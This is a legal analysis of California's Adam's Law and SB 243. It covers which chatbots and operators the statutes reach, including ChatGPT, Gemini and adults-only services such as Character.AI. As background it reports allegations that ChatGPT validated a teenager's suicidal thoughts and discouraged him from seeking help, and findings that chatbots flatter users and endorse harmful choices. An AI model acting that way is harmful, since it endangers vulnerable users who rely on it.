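# Which products count as companion chatbots, and who counts as an operator, under California's Adam's Law

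## How Adam's Law defines a companion chatbot and an operator

Adam's Law is a California statute that sets child-safety duties for "operators", the people or companies that make a "companion chatbot" available to users in the state. Roughly, a companion chatbot is a conversational AI system that can serve a person's social needs, as a friend, confidant or partner might. Whether the law covers a product depends almost entirely on these two terms, and neither has quite its everyday meaning. The law takes its definition of a companion chatbot from an earlier California statute, SB 243 of 2025, but its definition of an operator is new.

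### From SB 243 to Adam's Law

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 on 13 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires operators to tell users that a chatbot is artificial if they might think otherwise, and to keep a protocol against suicide and self-harm content. It also added three duties toward users the operator knows are minors. At about the same time, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill on chatbots for minors and promised to work with the Legislature on a new one that would build on SB 243. The advocacy group Common Sense Media and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, then proposed a ballot measure but shelved it after child-safety and civil-society groups objected, according to *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), a legislative staff analysis from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote SB 243, and Assemblymembers Rebecca Bauer-Kahan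 and Buffy Wicks built on that law's framework in a new bill, SB 1119. They named it after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. The Senate passed it 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to *A Victory for Children*, from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla, and Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026.

The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of its duties start on 1 July 2027 (Eichen and Leong, *Adam's Law*, written for the law firm ZwillGen, 2026). The chaptered text, which is the final version filed with the Secretary of State, gives the dates section by section (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). The duties on design, crisis response and privacy, in sections 21812, 21812.5 and 21813, start in July. Section 21811, on establishing users' ages, has no date of its own, so it starts in January. The repeal of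 SB 243's three duties towards known minors also takes effect in January. Read literally, the law leaves a six-month gap between the end of the old break reminders and the start of their replacements.

The final text matters because the bill changed a good deal before it reached that form. LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026) lists five sets of amendments, two of them in the second half of August. The successive digests at CalMatters (2026) show some of the provisions that were dropped, including a yearly risk assessment, a yearly public report by the Attorney General and punitive damages. Some summaries of the law, such as the one GovBuddy prints above the statute, still describe dropped provisions.

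### The elements of a companion chatbot

Adam's Law has no product definition of its own. Section 21810.5(f) simply refers to section 22601 of the Business and Professions Code, where SB 243 put its definition. In the text at LegiScan's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), a companion chatbot is an AI system that fits this description:

- it has "a natural language interface";
- it "provides adaptive, human-like responses to user inputs";
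- it "is capable of meeting a user's social needs";
- the words "including by exhibiting anthropomorphic features" then qualify that capability;
- and a last phrase, which an "and" joins to those words, reads "being able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions".

The requirements for a natural language interface and adaptive, human-like responses exclude very few products. A natural language interface lets a person type or speak ordinary sentences. The statute does not define "adaptive" or "human-like", but a reply is presumably adaptive if it changes with what the user has just written. Section 22601 also defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs. A menu of buttons leading to fixed answers would not meet these requirements, but nearly anything built on a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT,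 does.

The key phrase in the definition is "capable of", which makes it depend on what a system can do, whatever its maker designed or marketed it for. ZwillGen's *California Takes the Lead on AI ‘Companion Chatbot’ Regulation* (2025) contrasts this with the European Union's AI Act, which applies according to a system's intended purpose. A chatbot can meet SB 243's definition without having been built to meet emotional needs, as long as it is capable of meeting them. The staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection read the bill this way and counted general assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini as possible companion chatbots. TechNet, a technology trade group that opposed the bill, also read it broadly and complained that the definition "scopes in general-purpose AI systems". Because the Legislature's own staff and an opponent of the bill agree, this reading is probably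 safe, though it does not bind a court. However, the staff analysis introduces companion chatbots as agents "designed for sustained social interactions", which is narrower than the statute, and a defendant might well quote it.

Neither law explains what a "social need" is. The committee's analysis comes closest, giving friendship, romantic or erotic relationships, mentoring and therapy as examples of the needs that Replika, Character.AI and Nomi, three apps with customisable personas, claim to serve. If mentoring counts, a tutoring bot with a warm manner may be closer to meeting the definition of a companion chatbot than its maker thinks. The statute also sets no minimum number of users whose social needs the system must meet, and it refers to "a user's social needs", with "user" in the singular.

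Anthropomorphic features are traits that make software seem human. The statute doesn't list any, but the committee's staff mention first-person speech and emotional language. If those are enough, almost every current chatbot has anthropomorphic features.

The ability to sustain a relationship "across multiple interactions" is harder to interpret, because an interaction could be one exchange of messages or a whole conversation. In 2025, ZwillGen wrote that a human-like system "capable of multi-turn interactions" likely qualifies. Eichen and Leong, writing for the same firm a year later, also look for the ability to recall a user's past interactions. SB 243 gives this stricter reading some support. Its original text required a break reminder every three hours "for continuing companion chatbot interactions", and an interaction that can last three hours is a whole conversation.

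The definition cannot depend on whether a chatbot is actively recalling earlier conversations, because Adam's Law requires operators to turn off persistent conversational memory (the use of earlier conversations in later ones) for children by default. If a chatbot with its memory turned off were no longer a companion chatbot, an operator that complied with this requirement would no longer be covered by the law. The words "being able to" seem to avoid this problem, since a system with a memory feature still has the ability when the feature is turned off. It is still unclear whether a chatbot with no memory feature counts as a companion chatbot.

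### What "including by" does

Whether that doubtful case matters depends on how two words in the definition are read. On one reading, a companion chatbot must both have anthropomorphic features and be able to sustain a relationship. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025) lists both as elements of the definition. On the other reading, they are only examples of how a system might meet social needs, and a system that meets those needs in another way is still a companion chatbot.

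Ordinary drafting favours the second reading, since "including" usually introduces part of a larger set. The exclusion for voice devices points the same way. It applies only to a device that does not sustain a relationship across interactions, and that condition would have little to do if every companion chatbot already had to be able to sustain one. (It would still have something to do, because a device may be able to do a thing that it does not in fact do.)

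There are also decent arguments for the requirement reading. The two phrases are joined by "and", where a list of examples would more naturally have "or". SB 243 also uses "including" elsewhere to introduce something compulsory. Its provision on operators' self-harm protocols contains the phrase "including, but not limited to, by providing a notification" that refers the user to crisis services, and both ZwillGen and the Future of Privacy Forum treat that referral as a duty. The drafters used "but not limited to" in that provision to make the list open, but left it out of the definition.

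The example reading seems somewhat better, but it would be unwise to rely on it to decide a product's status. The dispute affects few products. A general assistant with a memory and a friendly manner has both features anyway. The dispute matters for chatbots that start every session afresh, and perhaps for ones with a deliberately flat, impersonal style.

### The three exclusions

Section 22601(b)(2) takes three kinds of product out of the definition:

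- A bot falls outside if its only use is customer service, a business's operations, "productivity and analysis related to source information", internal research or technical assistance.
- A bot in a video game falls outside if it can reply only about the game, and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct or keep up a conversation on anything else.
- A stand-alone speaker with a voice assistant falls outside if it neither sustains a relationship across interactions nor produces outputs likely to stir the user's emotions.

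ZwillGen's 2025 commentary concludes that even these exclusions help only systems that cannot engage with emotional or sensitive subjects. That is about right for games and close to right for speakers, where the condition concerns what the device does. The business exclusion has no such condition and depends on how the chatbot is used and how strictly a court reads the word "only". The law firm Crowell's *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities*, written before SB 243 became law, warned that a mainly commercial chatbot could fall within the definition if people can also use it for companionship.

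All this wording has been in force since 1 January 2026, the date of the official code that Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22601* copies. LegiScan's *CA SB867* (2026) lists section 22601 among the sections that SB 867, a bill on toys with companion chatbots, would amend. According to the daily record of the California Senate (2026), the Assembly passed the bill on 31 August 2026 and returned it to the Senate. Adam's Law takes its definition from section 22601 by cross-reference, so an amendment to that section could also change what Adam's Law covers. Anyone applying the definition in 2027 will need the version of section 22601 then in force.

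### Two definitions of "operator"

Both laws place their duties on an "operator" and define the term similarly, but the definitions differ in one word and in what follows it.

| | SB 243, section 22601(e) | Adam's Law, section 21810.5(j) |
|---|---|---|
| What the operator makes available | A "companion chatbot platform", meaning a platform on which users can engage with companion chatbots | A "companion chatbot" |
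| To whom | A user in California | A user in California |
| Services that do not allow children | No special treatment | Only the provisions on age determination, a published description of it, and enforcement |
| Colleges, for educational settings only | No exclusion | Excluded |
| An entity's own personnel, for the workplace only | No exclusion | Excluded |

The absence of the word "platform" from Adam's Law's definition of an operator won't matter in most cases, since a company that offers a chatbot in its own app offers both the chatbot and the platform. Practitioners tend to treat the two laws' definitions as the same. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims reads SB 243's operator as any entity that deploys a covered chatbot, and Eichen and Leong describe the two definitions as if they were one. The difference matters when one party runs a platform and another supplies a chatbot on it. SB 243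 most naturally applies to whoever runs the platform, but under Adam's Law the supplier of the chatbot may be an operator too. Neither definition sets a minimum size for an operator or requires it to charge money or be based in California.

Adam's Law then narrows its own definition in three ways:

- Outside the provisions on age determination, the published description and enforcement, "operator" means only an operator who allows users under 18 "once age has been determined".
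- A college or university is not an operator if it makes a companion chatbot available exclusively for use in educational settings.
- An entity is not an operator when it makes a companion chatbot available exclusively to its employees, contractors or other personnel for use at work.

The exclusion for services without child users was a late addition. The definition in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's summary of the 25 June 2026 draft includes the exclusions for colleges and employers but not this one.

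On a literal reading, the narrowed definition does not include an operator that never "determines" its users' ages. Section 21811 lets operators skip that step if they give every user the main protections for children. Otherwise, they can determine each user's age using the age signal that phones and computers will send to apps or, failing that, the standard in California's 2024 social media law. An operator that skips the step would still have to apply the child defaults and the privacy rules to everyone, but might not have to assess risks or commission audits. A court could easily refuse to exempt a service used by many children from audits on this ground, but the text leaves room for the argument.

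### How the two laws fit together

Under section 22606 of SB 243 and section 21817 of Adam's Law, each law's duties add to those under other law, so an operator can owe duties under both. The remaining provisions of SB 243 apply regardless of the user's age. The operator must give notice that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person could think it was. It must publish its protocol against suicide and self-harm content and warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors. From 1 July 2027, it must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention.

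A service that excludes everyone under 18 owes all of these duties under SB 243. Eichen and Leong point out that under Adam's Law it must only determine users' ages and publish a description of how it does so. A university's study chatbot could owe nothing under Adam's Law but every SB 243 duty if it meets the definition in section 22601.

TechNet objected to this overlap while the bill was in committee. Later amendments addressed some of its complaints by repealing SB 243's duties towards known minors, which removed a duplicate set of reminders and a conflict between two legal standards for sexual content. Section 22602 still requires a crisis protocol for all users, and section 21812 requires another for children. Neither law specifies how the two protocols should work together.

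An operator that allows children to use its chatbot must assess and mitigate the risks to them before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot. By default, it must turn off memory and push notifications and limit children to one hour per session and two hours a day, and only a parent can change these settings. It must also take reasonable measures against fourteen kinds of output, including encouraging self-harm and simulating romantic interest. It must have an independent audit by 1 January 2029, or before launch if that is later, and every two years after that. Operators with under $500 million in yearly revenue are exempt from audits until 2032. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and up to $15,000 for each intentional one, and a child who suffers actual harm can sue over breaches of the main safety duties.

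### Who decides what the terms mean

Adam's Law does not direct any agency to settle the definitions in advance. The June draft would have required the Attorney General to write regulations on audits but not on the definitions, and the enacted text on GovBuddy omits that requirement. Eichen and Leong expect the Attorney General's rules under the 2024 social media law to set the standard for age determination, but those rules will not define a companion chatbot.

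That leaves prosecutors, who choose which operators to sue, and the courts. The first rulings may well come under SB 243. Since January 2026, its section 22605 has allowed anyone injured by a violation to sue for the greater of their actual damages or $1,000 per violation. Both laws define a companion chatbot the same way, so a judge's reading of "capable of" or "including by" in an SB 243 case would in practice carry over to Adam's Law.

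### Questions to put to any product

The definitions are easiest to apply in the order below. A company with several chatbots has to work through the questions for each one, because the definitions apply to each chatbot separately.

1. Does the user converse in ordinary language with an AI system whose replies adapt to the user and resemble a person's? If not, neither law applies.
2. Can the system meet a user's social needs, whatever its maker intended? A human-like manner and an ability to carry a relationship from one conversation to the next are the strongest signs. If it cannot, neither law applies.
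3. Does the product meet every condition of one of the three exclusions, including the words "only" and "cannot"? If so, neither law applies.
4. Who makes the chatbot available to users in California (for Adam's Law), and who makes the platform available (for SB 243)? The answers may be different people, and there may be more than one.
5. Is that person a college offering the chatbot exclusively for educational settings, or an entity offering it exclusively to its own personnel for work? If so, Adam's Law drops out and only question 8 remains.
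6. Does the operator determine users' ages, or does it give everyone the protections for children?
7. If it determines ages, does it then allow anyone under 18 to use the chatbot? If it does, all of Adam's Law applies. If it does not, the operator owes age determination and a published description of it, and prosecutors can enforce both.
8. Which SB 243 duties does the platform's operator owe? This question arises for every chatbot that is still in play after question 3, whatever the answers to questions 5 to 7.

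## ChatGPT and other general assistants

Adam Raine, for whom the law is named, used ChatGPT, a general assistant, meaning a chatbot offered for many tasks, such as schoolwork, writing and looking things up. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, are suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. According to a summary by staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, they allege that ChatGPT validated Adam's suicidal thoughts over several months and discouraged him from seeking his family's help. The alleged events happened before California had a companion chatbot law, so the lawsuit will not settle whether ChatGPT meets the definition in section 22601. ChatGPT and Google's assistant, Gemini, very probably both meet it. But neither statute names a product, and the Legislature's committees described the category in ways that are hard to reconcile.

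The Raine case played a part in both laws. In August 2025, while SB 243 was still before the Legislature, Padilla wrote in a letter to his colleagues about the case that ChatGPT had presented itself as the only one who could understand Adam's pain (California State Senate, 2025). Adam's Law requires reasonable measures to keep a chatbot from claiming to understand a child through a special relationship, or from discouraging a child from taking safety concerns to an appropriate adult (GovBuddy). Both clauses closely resemble what Padilla and the Raines say ChatGPT did. When the bill passed, the parents issued a statement thanking lawmakers for "companion chatbot safety legislation" (Office of Senator Steve Padilla).

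Whether Adam's Law covers ChatGPT has to be decided from the words of the definition of a companion chatbot. A court would hesitate to hold that a law with this name and these prohibitions does not cover the product that prompted it, but the statute gives that argument about purpose only modest support. The new chapter contains the name "Adam's Law" but no account of the case, and the bill's only legislative findings concern the confidentiality of audit reports.

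### Applying the definition

ChatGPT and Gemini have natural language interfaces and give adaptive, human-like responses. Any serious argument will be about whether they can meet social needs and sustain a relationship.

Much of the evidence on whether ChatGPT can meet social needs comes from OpenAI itself. *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*, a joint post by OpenAI and MIT Media Lab about their research, says that OpenAI did not design ChatGPT to replace or imitate human company, "but people may choose to use it that way". That design intent would help OpenAI if the law depended on intended purpose. Under a functional definition, how people may use ChatGPT matters more, because they can use it as a friend only if it can serve as one, at least to some extent.

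OpenAI's safety report on GPT-4o, an earlier model behind ChatGPT, provides similar evidence. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2026), an analysis for a hearing on 21 April, quotes it at length. OpenAI reported that some early testers had used language that suggested a bond with the model, and warned that users might form social relationships with the AI and feel less need for human contact. It is hard to argue that a chatbot that can have that effect does not meet a social need.

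The privacy committee's staff cite Altman's comparison of ChatGPT to the AI in the film *Her* and his announcement that it can "act like a friend". He has also called "emotional overreliance" on the technology a "really common thing" among young people, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Meet OpenAI’s ChatGPT for Teens, which doesn’t talk about sex or suicide*.

The same staff gave four reasons for treating general assistants as possible companion chatbots: many speak in the first person, use emotional language, can recall information from earlier chats, and can be highly sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. First-person speech and emotional language are anthropomorphic features, and recall is relevant to whether a system can sustain a relationship. Sycophancy is not part of the definition, but it may help explain why people come back. The staff cite Stanford computer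 scientists who found that AI answers endorsed users' deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often than people's answers did, and that users came to trust sycophantic systems more.

ChatGPT's memory feature is the best evidence that it can sustain a relationship. In *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety* (O'Leary, 2026), the company's vice president for global policy explained that ChatGPT can remember information and preferences from earlier conversations, so teenagers don't have to restart a long project each time. She had studying in mind, but the same feature lets a user who has confided in ChatGPT about a quarrel or a bereavement return to the subject without explaining it again.

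Eichen and Leong consider it enough that a chatbot recalls past interactions and can meet social needs "when prompted to do so", so a chatbot may count even if it acts as a companion only when the user asks. They are more cautious than the committee's staff about how far this goes, and conclude that the law is likely to capture "some general purpose chatbots". That wording could exclude assistants without memory, and perhaps those whose makers have effectively trained them not to hold personal conversations, but it seems unlikely to exclude ChatGPT.

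The analysis for Gemini is the same, with less public evidence to draw on. The staff named it beside ChatGPT, but all the embarrassing quotations are from Altman. That matters less than it might, because the definition does not depend on what executives say. A court would ask whether Gemini will talk about personal matters in a human-like way, which is easy to show, and whether it can draw on earlier chats, which a plaintiff would have to prove for the version the child used. The staff fairly plainly consider Gemini a companion chatbot, since they list Google's safeguards for teenage Gemini users, along with OpenAI's for ChatGPT and xAI's for Grok, among the steps that companies have taken with "their companion chatbots".

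The same analysis would apply beyond the two best-known products, to assistants such as Microsoft's Copilot and Anthropic's Claude, although Anthropic does not allow users under 18. A custom version of ChatGPT built by someone other than OpenAI can also meet the definition, though it may have a different operator.

### The conflicting committee descriptions

The strongest support for the opposite view comes from the Assembly's other policy committee. Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *Companion chatbots* (2026), an analysis for a hearing on 16 June, opens by describing companion chatbots as AI systems "marketed specifically to provide users with emotional support", to simulate friendship or romance and to fulfil social needs. Its staff later contrast "general-purpose models like ChatGPT or Gemini" with Replika and Character.AI, which they say are explicitly designed to form lasting, personalised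 bonds with users. Ordinary English also supports this view, since few people would call a program they use for spreadsheets a companion.

Two weeks later, for the hearing on 1 July, the privacy committee's staff wrote that general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Gemini "can also be companion chatbots". The bill's definition of a companion chatbot had stayed the same since then, although other parts of the bill had changed.

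The privacy committee's description is better evidence because it is later, gives reasons that match elements of the definition, and fits the text on LegiScan, which uses the word "capable" but not "marketed". The judiciary staff summarised the statutory definition accurately in their section on existing law. Their narrower description is in the synopsis and background comments, which read more like an introduction to the subject than an interpretation of section 22601.

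The judiciary staff did not keep to their own distinction either. Among the dangers of companion chatbots, they cite a report that GPT-4o endorsed a user's decision to stop taking psychiatric medication, and an article about people who became obsessed with ChatGPT. The Senate's staff did something similar in April. They defined companion chatbots as tools that "simulate human connection", a definition that is not based on marketing, or entirely on function. They then listed the death of a 16-year-old among the harms "caused by these companion chatbots", with a footnote to an article on Adam Raine. The privacy committee's staff list eight cases in which someone has alleged that a chatbot contributed to self-harm or violence, six involving ChatGPT and two involving Character.AI.

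The exclusions in section 22601 are also evidence that the definition isn't limited to products marketed for companionship. They cover certain customer service bots, video game characters and smart speakers, which companies seldom market as companions, so a definition with that limit would hardly have needed to exclude them. Some details of Adam's Law also make more sense for general assistants than for romantic companion chatbots. One provision lets a chatbot recommend products to a child who explicitly asks for recommendations, and another excludes a user's "educational settings" from the definition of persistent memory.

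TechNet argued that because the definition was so broad, the rules had to suit "general productivity assistants accessed by a 17-year-old for school work" as well as tools designed for companionship. It thought several of the bill's defaults were inappropriate as universal rules: the session and daily time limits, a ban on notifications at night and during school hours, and a mode that deleted children's conversations within 48 hours.

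The Legislature could have narrowed the definition in response, but it left the definition unchanged while revising other parts of the bill. It dropped the deletion rule, relaxed the treatment of memory for older teenagers, and turned the partial ban on notifications into a default ban at all hours. It kept the time limits. Legislators had notice of the point from both TechNet and the committee's staff, who shared TechNet's reading and printed its complaint in the same document. The staff's agreement matters because TechNet, as an opponent, had a reason to exaggerate the bill's reach.

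California courts generally begin with the words of a statute in context and go no further if the meaning is clear. If the words reasonably allow more than one meaning, courts turn to legislative history, regularly including committee analyses. An analysis is only evidence, written by staff about the version of the bill then pending, and it cannot override the text. If two analyses contradict each other, a court may give neither any weight and return to the words "capable of".

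Courts give less weight to the views of individual legislators, because the members who voted for a bill may not have shared them. That weakens Padilla's letter as evidence, though it helps a little that he sent it to colleagues before the vote. It also weakens *OpenAI Announces “Erotica” for ChatGPT Days After Lobbying Against Child Safety Legislation* (Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, 2025). In it, Bauer-Kahan, who later co-authored Adam's Law, accused OpenAI of adding the features that make its products most dangerous for children, just after Newsom vetoed her own chatbot bill. The statement shows that she had ChatGPT in mind, but not that the Legislature did.

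The ordinary meaning of "companion" is also unlikely to keep a general assistant outside the law's scope, because a statutory definition normally displaces a term's everyday sense. A court might still use the everyday sense to resolve a doubt about the definition, such as how much of a relationship a chatbot must be able to sustain.

The 2026 committee analyses would be less useful to both sides in a lawsuit under SB 243 than in one under Adam's Law. They belong to the history of Adam's Law, which adopted SB 243's definition by cross-reference. SB 243 dates from 2025, and courts are wary of using later documents to show what an earlier Legislature meant, so both sides would have to rely more on the statute's text.

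### How often people use assistants for company

The most useful recent figures on teenagers come from the Pew Research Center. McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *How Teens Use and View AI*, report an online survey of 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17, whom the polling firm Ipsos recruited through their parents. It ran from 25 September to 9 October 2025 and has a margin of error of 3.3 percentage points. The shares of teenagers who said they had ever used a chatbot for each purpose were:

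- 57% to search for information;
- 54% for help with schoolwork;
- 47% for fun or entertainment;
- 16% for casual conversation;
- 12% for emotional support or advice.

The survey grouped all chatbots together, so it does not show how many of the 12% confided in ChatGPT and how many in an app such as Character.AI. Other Pew figures, reported in Engadget's *Nearly one-third of teens use AI chatbots daily*, help a little. They show that 59% of teenagers had used ChatGPT and 23% had used Gemini, but only 9% had used Character.AI. Even if all of that 9% had used Character.AI for casual conversation, about seven of the 16 percentage points would be left for other products, most likely ChatGPT. The same calculation for emotional support leaves only three points, which is within the margin of error.

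Other surveys report much higher numbers. Ortutay cites a 2025 Common Sense Media study in which more than 70% of American teenagers turned to chatbots for companionship and half used AI companions regularly. Gizmodo cites a finding from the same organisation that about one in three use chatbots for social interaction and relationships. Sampling error cannot explain a range from 12% to 70%. The surveys probably measure different things, since "companionship" can mean anything from joking with a character for a few minutes to confiding in one every night. Pew's narrower question seems a better measure of emotional reliance. The Digital Wellness Lab (2026) studied teenagers in several countries and also found that learning and research were the main uses, though a growing share, particularly in Brazil, sought personal advice and even social connection.

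Surveys depend on what people remember and will admit, but *How People Use ChatGPT*, a National Bureau of Economic Research paper by OpenAI and a Harvard economist, examined actual conversations. The sample was 1.58 million messages drawn at random from over 1.1 million conversations, according to *What ChatGPT Users Want*. Only 1.9% of conversations were about relationships, feelings or personal reflections, compared with 28.3% for practical guidance, according to Tech.co's *73% of ChatGPT Uses Are Non-Work Related, OpenAI Study Finds*.

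This is good evidence that emotional use is a small part of what adults do with ChatGPT, but poor evidence about children, because the researchers excluded users under 18. The 1.9% is also a share of conversations, not of people, so someone who confides in ChatGPT once a month and asks it for recipes every day adds very little to it. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users at the time, so the number who sometimes confide in it could still be large.

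The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff quote a very different result from an article in *MIT Technology Review*, which reports that sexual role-play was the second most popular use in an analysis of a million ChatGPT logs. Both results could be right only if they describe different groups of users or different periods. For ChatGPT's adult users as a whole, the random sample from OpenAI's own service is more reliable.

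In a letter to Newsom supporting the bill, OpenAI (2026) said that in any one week, almost 90% of ChatGPT's teenage users go to it to learn, look things up, build skills or get work done. The figure may well be accurate, but the same teenagers may also use ChatGPT for company, and the figure doesn't measure how many do.

None of these numbers settles whether ChatGPT meets the definition. Section 22601 depends on whether a system is capable of meeting a user's social needs, even if most people don't use it that way. OpenAI could not exempt ChatGPT just by proving that 98% of conversations concern homework, code and recipes.

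Frequency matters indirectly, as evidence of what the system can do. It may also matter if a court looks for a limit on the words "capable of", which might otherwise cover any program in which a lonely person could confide. A sensible limit would be whether the system can meet social needs in ordinary, foreseeable use. General assistants would meet that test too. About one American teenager in eight has sought emotional support or advice from a chatbot, and ChatGPT is the chatbot that most of them have used.

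### OpenAI's support for the bill

OpenAI's public statements in support of the bill don't argue that ChatGPT falls outside it. In its letter to Newsom of 28 August 2026, three days before the final vote, the company presented ChatGPT for Teens as its way of putting the bill's protections into practice. It had launched that version, for users aged 13 to 17, ten days before the letter. O'Leary's public statement of 31 August implies more directly that the bill covers ChatGPT. She wrote that policymakers had sought to preserve access to useful features, "including responsible uses of ChatGPT’s memory feature". They would not have needed to preserve that feature if the bill did not apply to ChatGPT.

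This falls short of a formal concession. Neither document contains the word "companion", except in the bill's title in the letter's heading. OpenAI could also take a different position in court, where the judge would decide what the statute means. But a prosecutor would quote both documents.

The negotiations suggest the same expectation of coverage, since companies best known for general assistants would have had little reason to bargain over a law that covered only Replika and its rivals. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) reported that O'Leary worked with the bill's three authors, and that a source recalled "moments of intense negotiation" without disclosing the contested points. OpenAI said its role was to educate policymakers about how current models work. It also told them that chatbots, unlike social media, have no continuous scroll,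 and that most teenagers use the technology for specific projects. An OpenAI spokesperson said Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon were "equally involved".

Gizmodo covered reports that Altman had reached out to Newsom shortly before the vote, though a person familiar with the matter denied that the two had spoken directly that week. OpenAI had by then accepted the general idea of such rules. In January 2026, it backed a ballot measure that, according to Common Sense Media (2026), would have prevented manipulation through emotional dependency or simulated romantic relationships.

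### Whether a child's account can drop out

ChatGPT is open to teenagers, so if it is a companion chatbot, OpenAI will have to meet all the duties in Adam's Law. Those duties are puzzling because they require the child's version of a chatbot to lack some of the traits that make a chatbot a companion.

ChatGPT for Teens is already supposed to lack some of them. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says that the chatbot should not use romantic language with teenagers, encourage emotional dependence, or imply that it has feelings or consciousness. Allison Mishkin, OpenAI's head of child development, told Ortutay that the company had looked for cues that might make a teenager "kind of develop a relationship to it". If these measures worked perfectly, OpenAI could argue that the teenage version cannot sustain a relationship and is therefore not a companion chatbot.

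The argument is self-defeating because Adam's Law itself requires reasonable measures against much the same behaviour: simulated romantic interest, claims of emotion or consciousness, encouragement to rely on the chatbot for emotional support, and excessive flattery. If compliance took a chatbot outside the law, its operator could drop the safeguards, and the law would then apply again. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards — but Safety Gaps Remain* notes that the safeguards cannot guarantee an appropriate response every time. Even a chatbot that follows all of them can still be a patient listener or something like a mentor, which may be enough to meet a social need.

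Persistent memory raises the same problem in a sharper form, because the ability to sustain a relationship is in the definition itself. The rule on memory is more detailed than "off by default", and it depends on the child's age:

- For a child under 16, the operator must turn persistent memory off by default, and only a parent with a linked account can turn it on.
- For a child of 16 or 17, the operator may apparently provide memory by default if it has effective guardrails. These could be controls that stop memory from reviving conversations on risky topics, or limits on long conversations.
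- For the same older group, saved conversations that the child can choose to continue do not count as persistent memory, as long as the operator does not use them to build a durable profile.

At every age, the definition of persistent memory excludes information that the chatbot needs to keep the child safe, identify the user or apply the user's preferences. A 15-year-old's account can therefore still retain some information with memory off. A 17-year-old's account may lawfully retain a great deal, and a single saved conversation that the teenager reopens every night for months could sustain a relationship without any other memory.

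Even for the 15-year-old, the chatbot probably still meets the definition, because turning memory off on one account does not change what the system can do, and a parent can turn it back on. The drafters evidently assumed this, since they required operators of companion chatbots to disable memory and also to apply time limits, crisis protocols and content safeguards to the same accounts. Those other requirements would be pointless if the law stopped applying once memory was off.

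OpenAI could reply that a court should judge ChatGPT for Teens as a separate product because it has its own name and launch. That argument might succeed if the company built a distinct system that had no memory for any user. It is weak for the present product because O'Leary defended memory as a useful part of the teenage version.

A temporary chat, which the assistant does not save and which does not draw on earlier conversations, is a closer case. Adam's Law does not require operators to offer this mode, so a court could exclude it from the definition without the contradiction that arises for children's accounts. But the user is still talking to the same system and can leave the mode at any time. If temporary chats were exempt, a child could escape the time limits and the crisis protocol by opening one. Because the definition focuses on the system's abilities, a court could avoid that result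 and probably would.

The definition may not cover an assistant that has no memory for any user and keeps no conversations to reopen. The words "being able to" don't bring it in, because it has no memory feature that could be switched back on. It could still comfort a lonely person for an evening, but whether that is enough depends on whether "including by" introduces examples or requirements. Eichen and Leong insist on recall, which would exclude it. ChatGPT is not such an assistant, but a smaller developer could choose to leave memory out altogether. That would give children one of the protections the law requires, and might free the developer from having to provide any of the others.

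## Character.AI, Claude and other services that bar users under 18

A company can offer a product that is plainly a companion chatbot and still owe very little under Adam's Law, because most of the law applies only to operators that let children use their products. Character.AI is the best example. Its maker could hardly argue that it cannot meet social needs, since staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection list it among the apps explicitly marketed to meet them.

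In October 2025, Character.AI announced a ban on users under 18. It was facing several lawsuits, including one over the suicide of a teenage user, Sewell Setzer III. Another family alleges that its chatbots manipulated 13-year-old Juliana Peralta and encouraged her isolation. She died by suicide in Colorado in 2023. According to the committee's staff, Character.AI also added age verification, crisis resources and screen-time notifications.

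Most of Adam's Law will not apply to Character.AI if those age checks meet the law's standard. Replika is just as clearly a companion chatbot, and it would also avoid most of the law if it kept out everyone under 18 and determined ages by a method the law accepts. The same is true of Claude, Anthropic's general assistant, which is closed to under-18s but probably meets the product definition for the same reasons as ChatGPT.

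### What an adults-only service still owes

The exclusion is in the definition of "operator" in section 21810.5(j). Paragraph (1)(A) covers anyone who makes a companion chatbot available to a user in California. For all but three provisions of the chapter, paragraph (1)(B) narrows the term to someone who "allows child users" after age determination under section 21811. An operator must therefore determine its users' ages, and its other duties depend on whether it allows children to keep using the chatbot.

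The result, on the text at GovBuddy, is two very different sets of duties:

| | Operator that allows children | Operator that determines ages and excludes children |
|---|---|---|
| Age determination (21811) | Yes | Yes |
| Published document (21812) | A child safety policy | A description of how it determines ages |
| Risk assessment before release (21812(a)) | Yes | No |
| Crisis protocol, time limits and other child safeguards (21812(d)) | Yes | No |
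| Keeping records of conversations that show serious self-harm or a risk of it (21812.5) | Yes | No |
| Limits on advertising and use of data (21813) | Yes | No |
| Independent audits (21814) | Yes, with a delay for smaller operators | No |
| Lawsuits by public prosecutors (21816) | Yes | Yes |
| Remaining duties under SB 243 | Yes | Yes |

Under section 21816, the enforcement provision, a child can sue only over breaches of the main safeguards in section 21812(d), which an adults-only service does not have to provide. Only public prosecutors can therefore enforce the law against such a service, and they can seek penalties for each affected child. If a negligent age check let in 1,000 children, and a court counted one violation for each, the maximum penalty would be $5 million.

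A family could still sue under SB 243 if, for example, the service had no protocol against self-harm content and someone was injured as a result. Families can also bring ordinary negligence claims, because section 21817 leaves other law in place.

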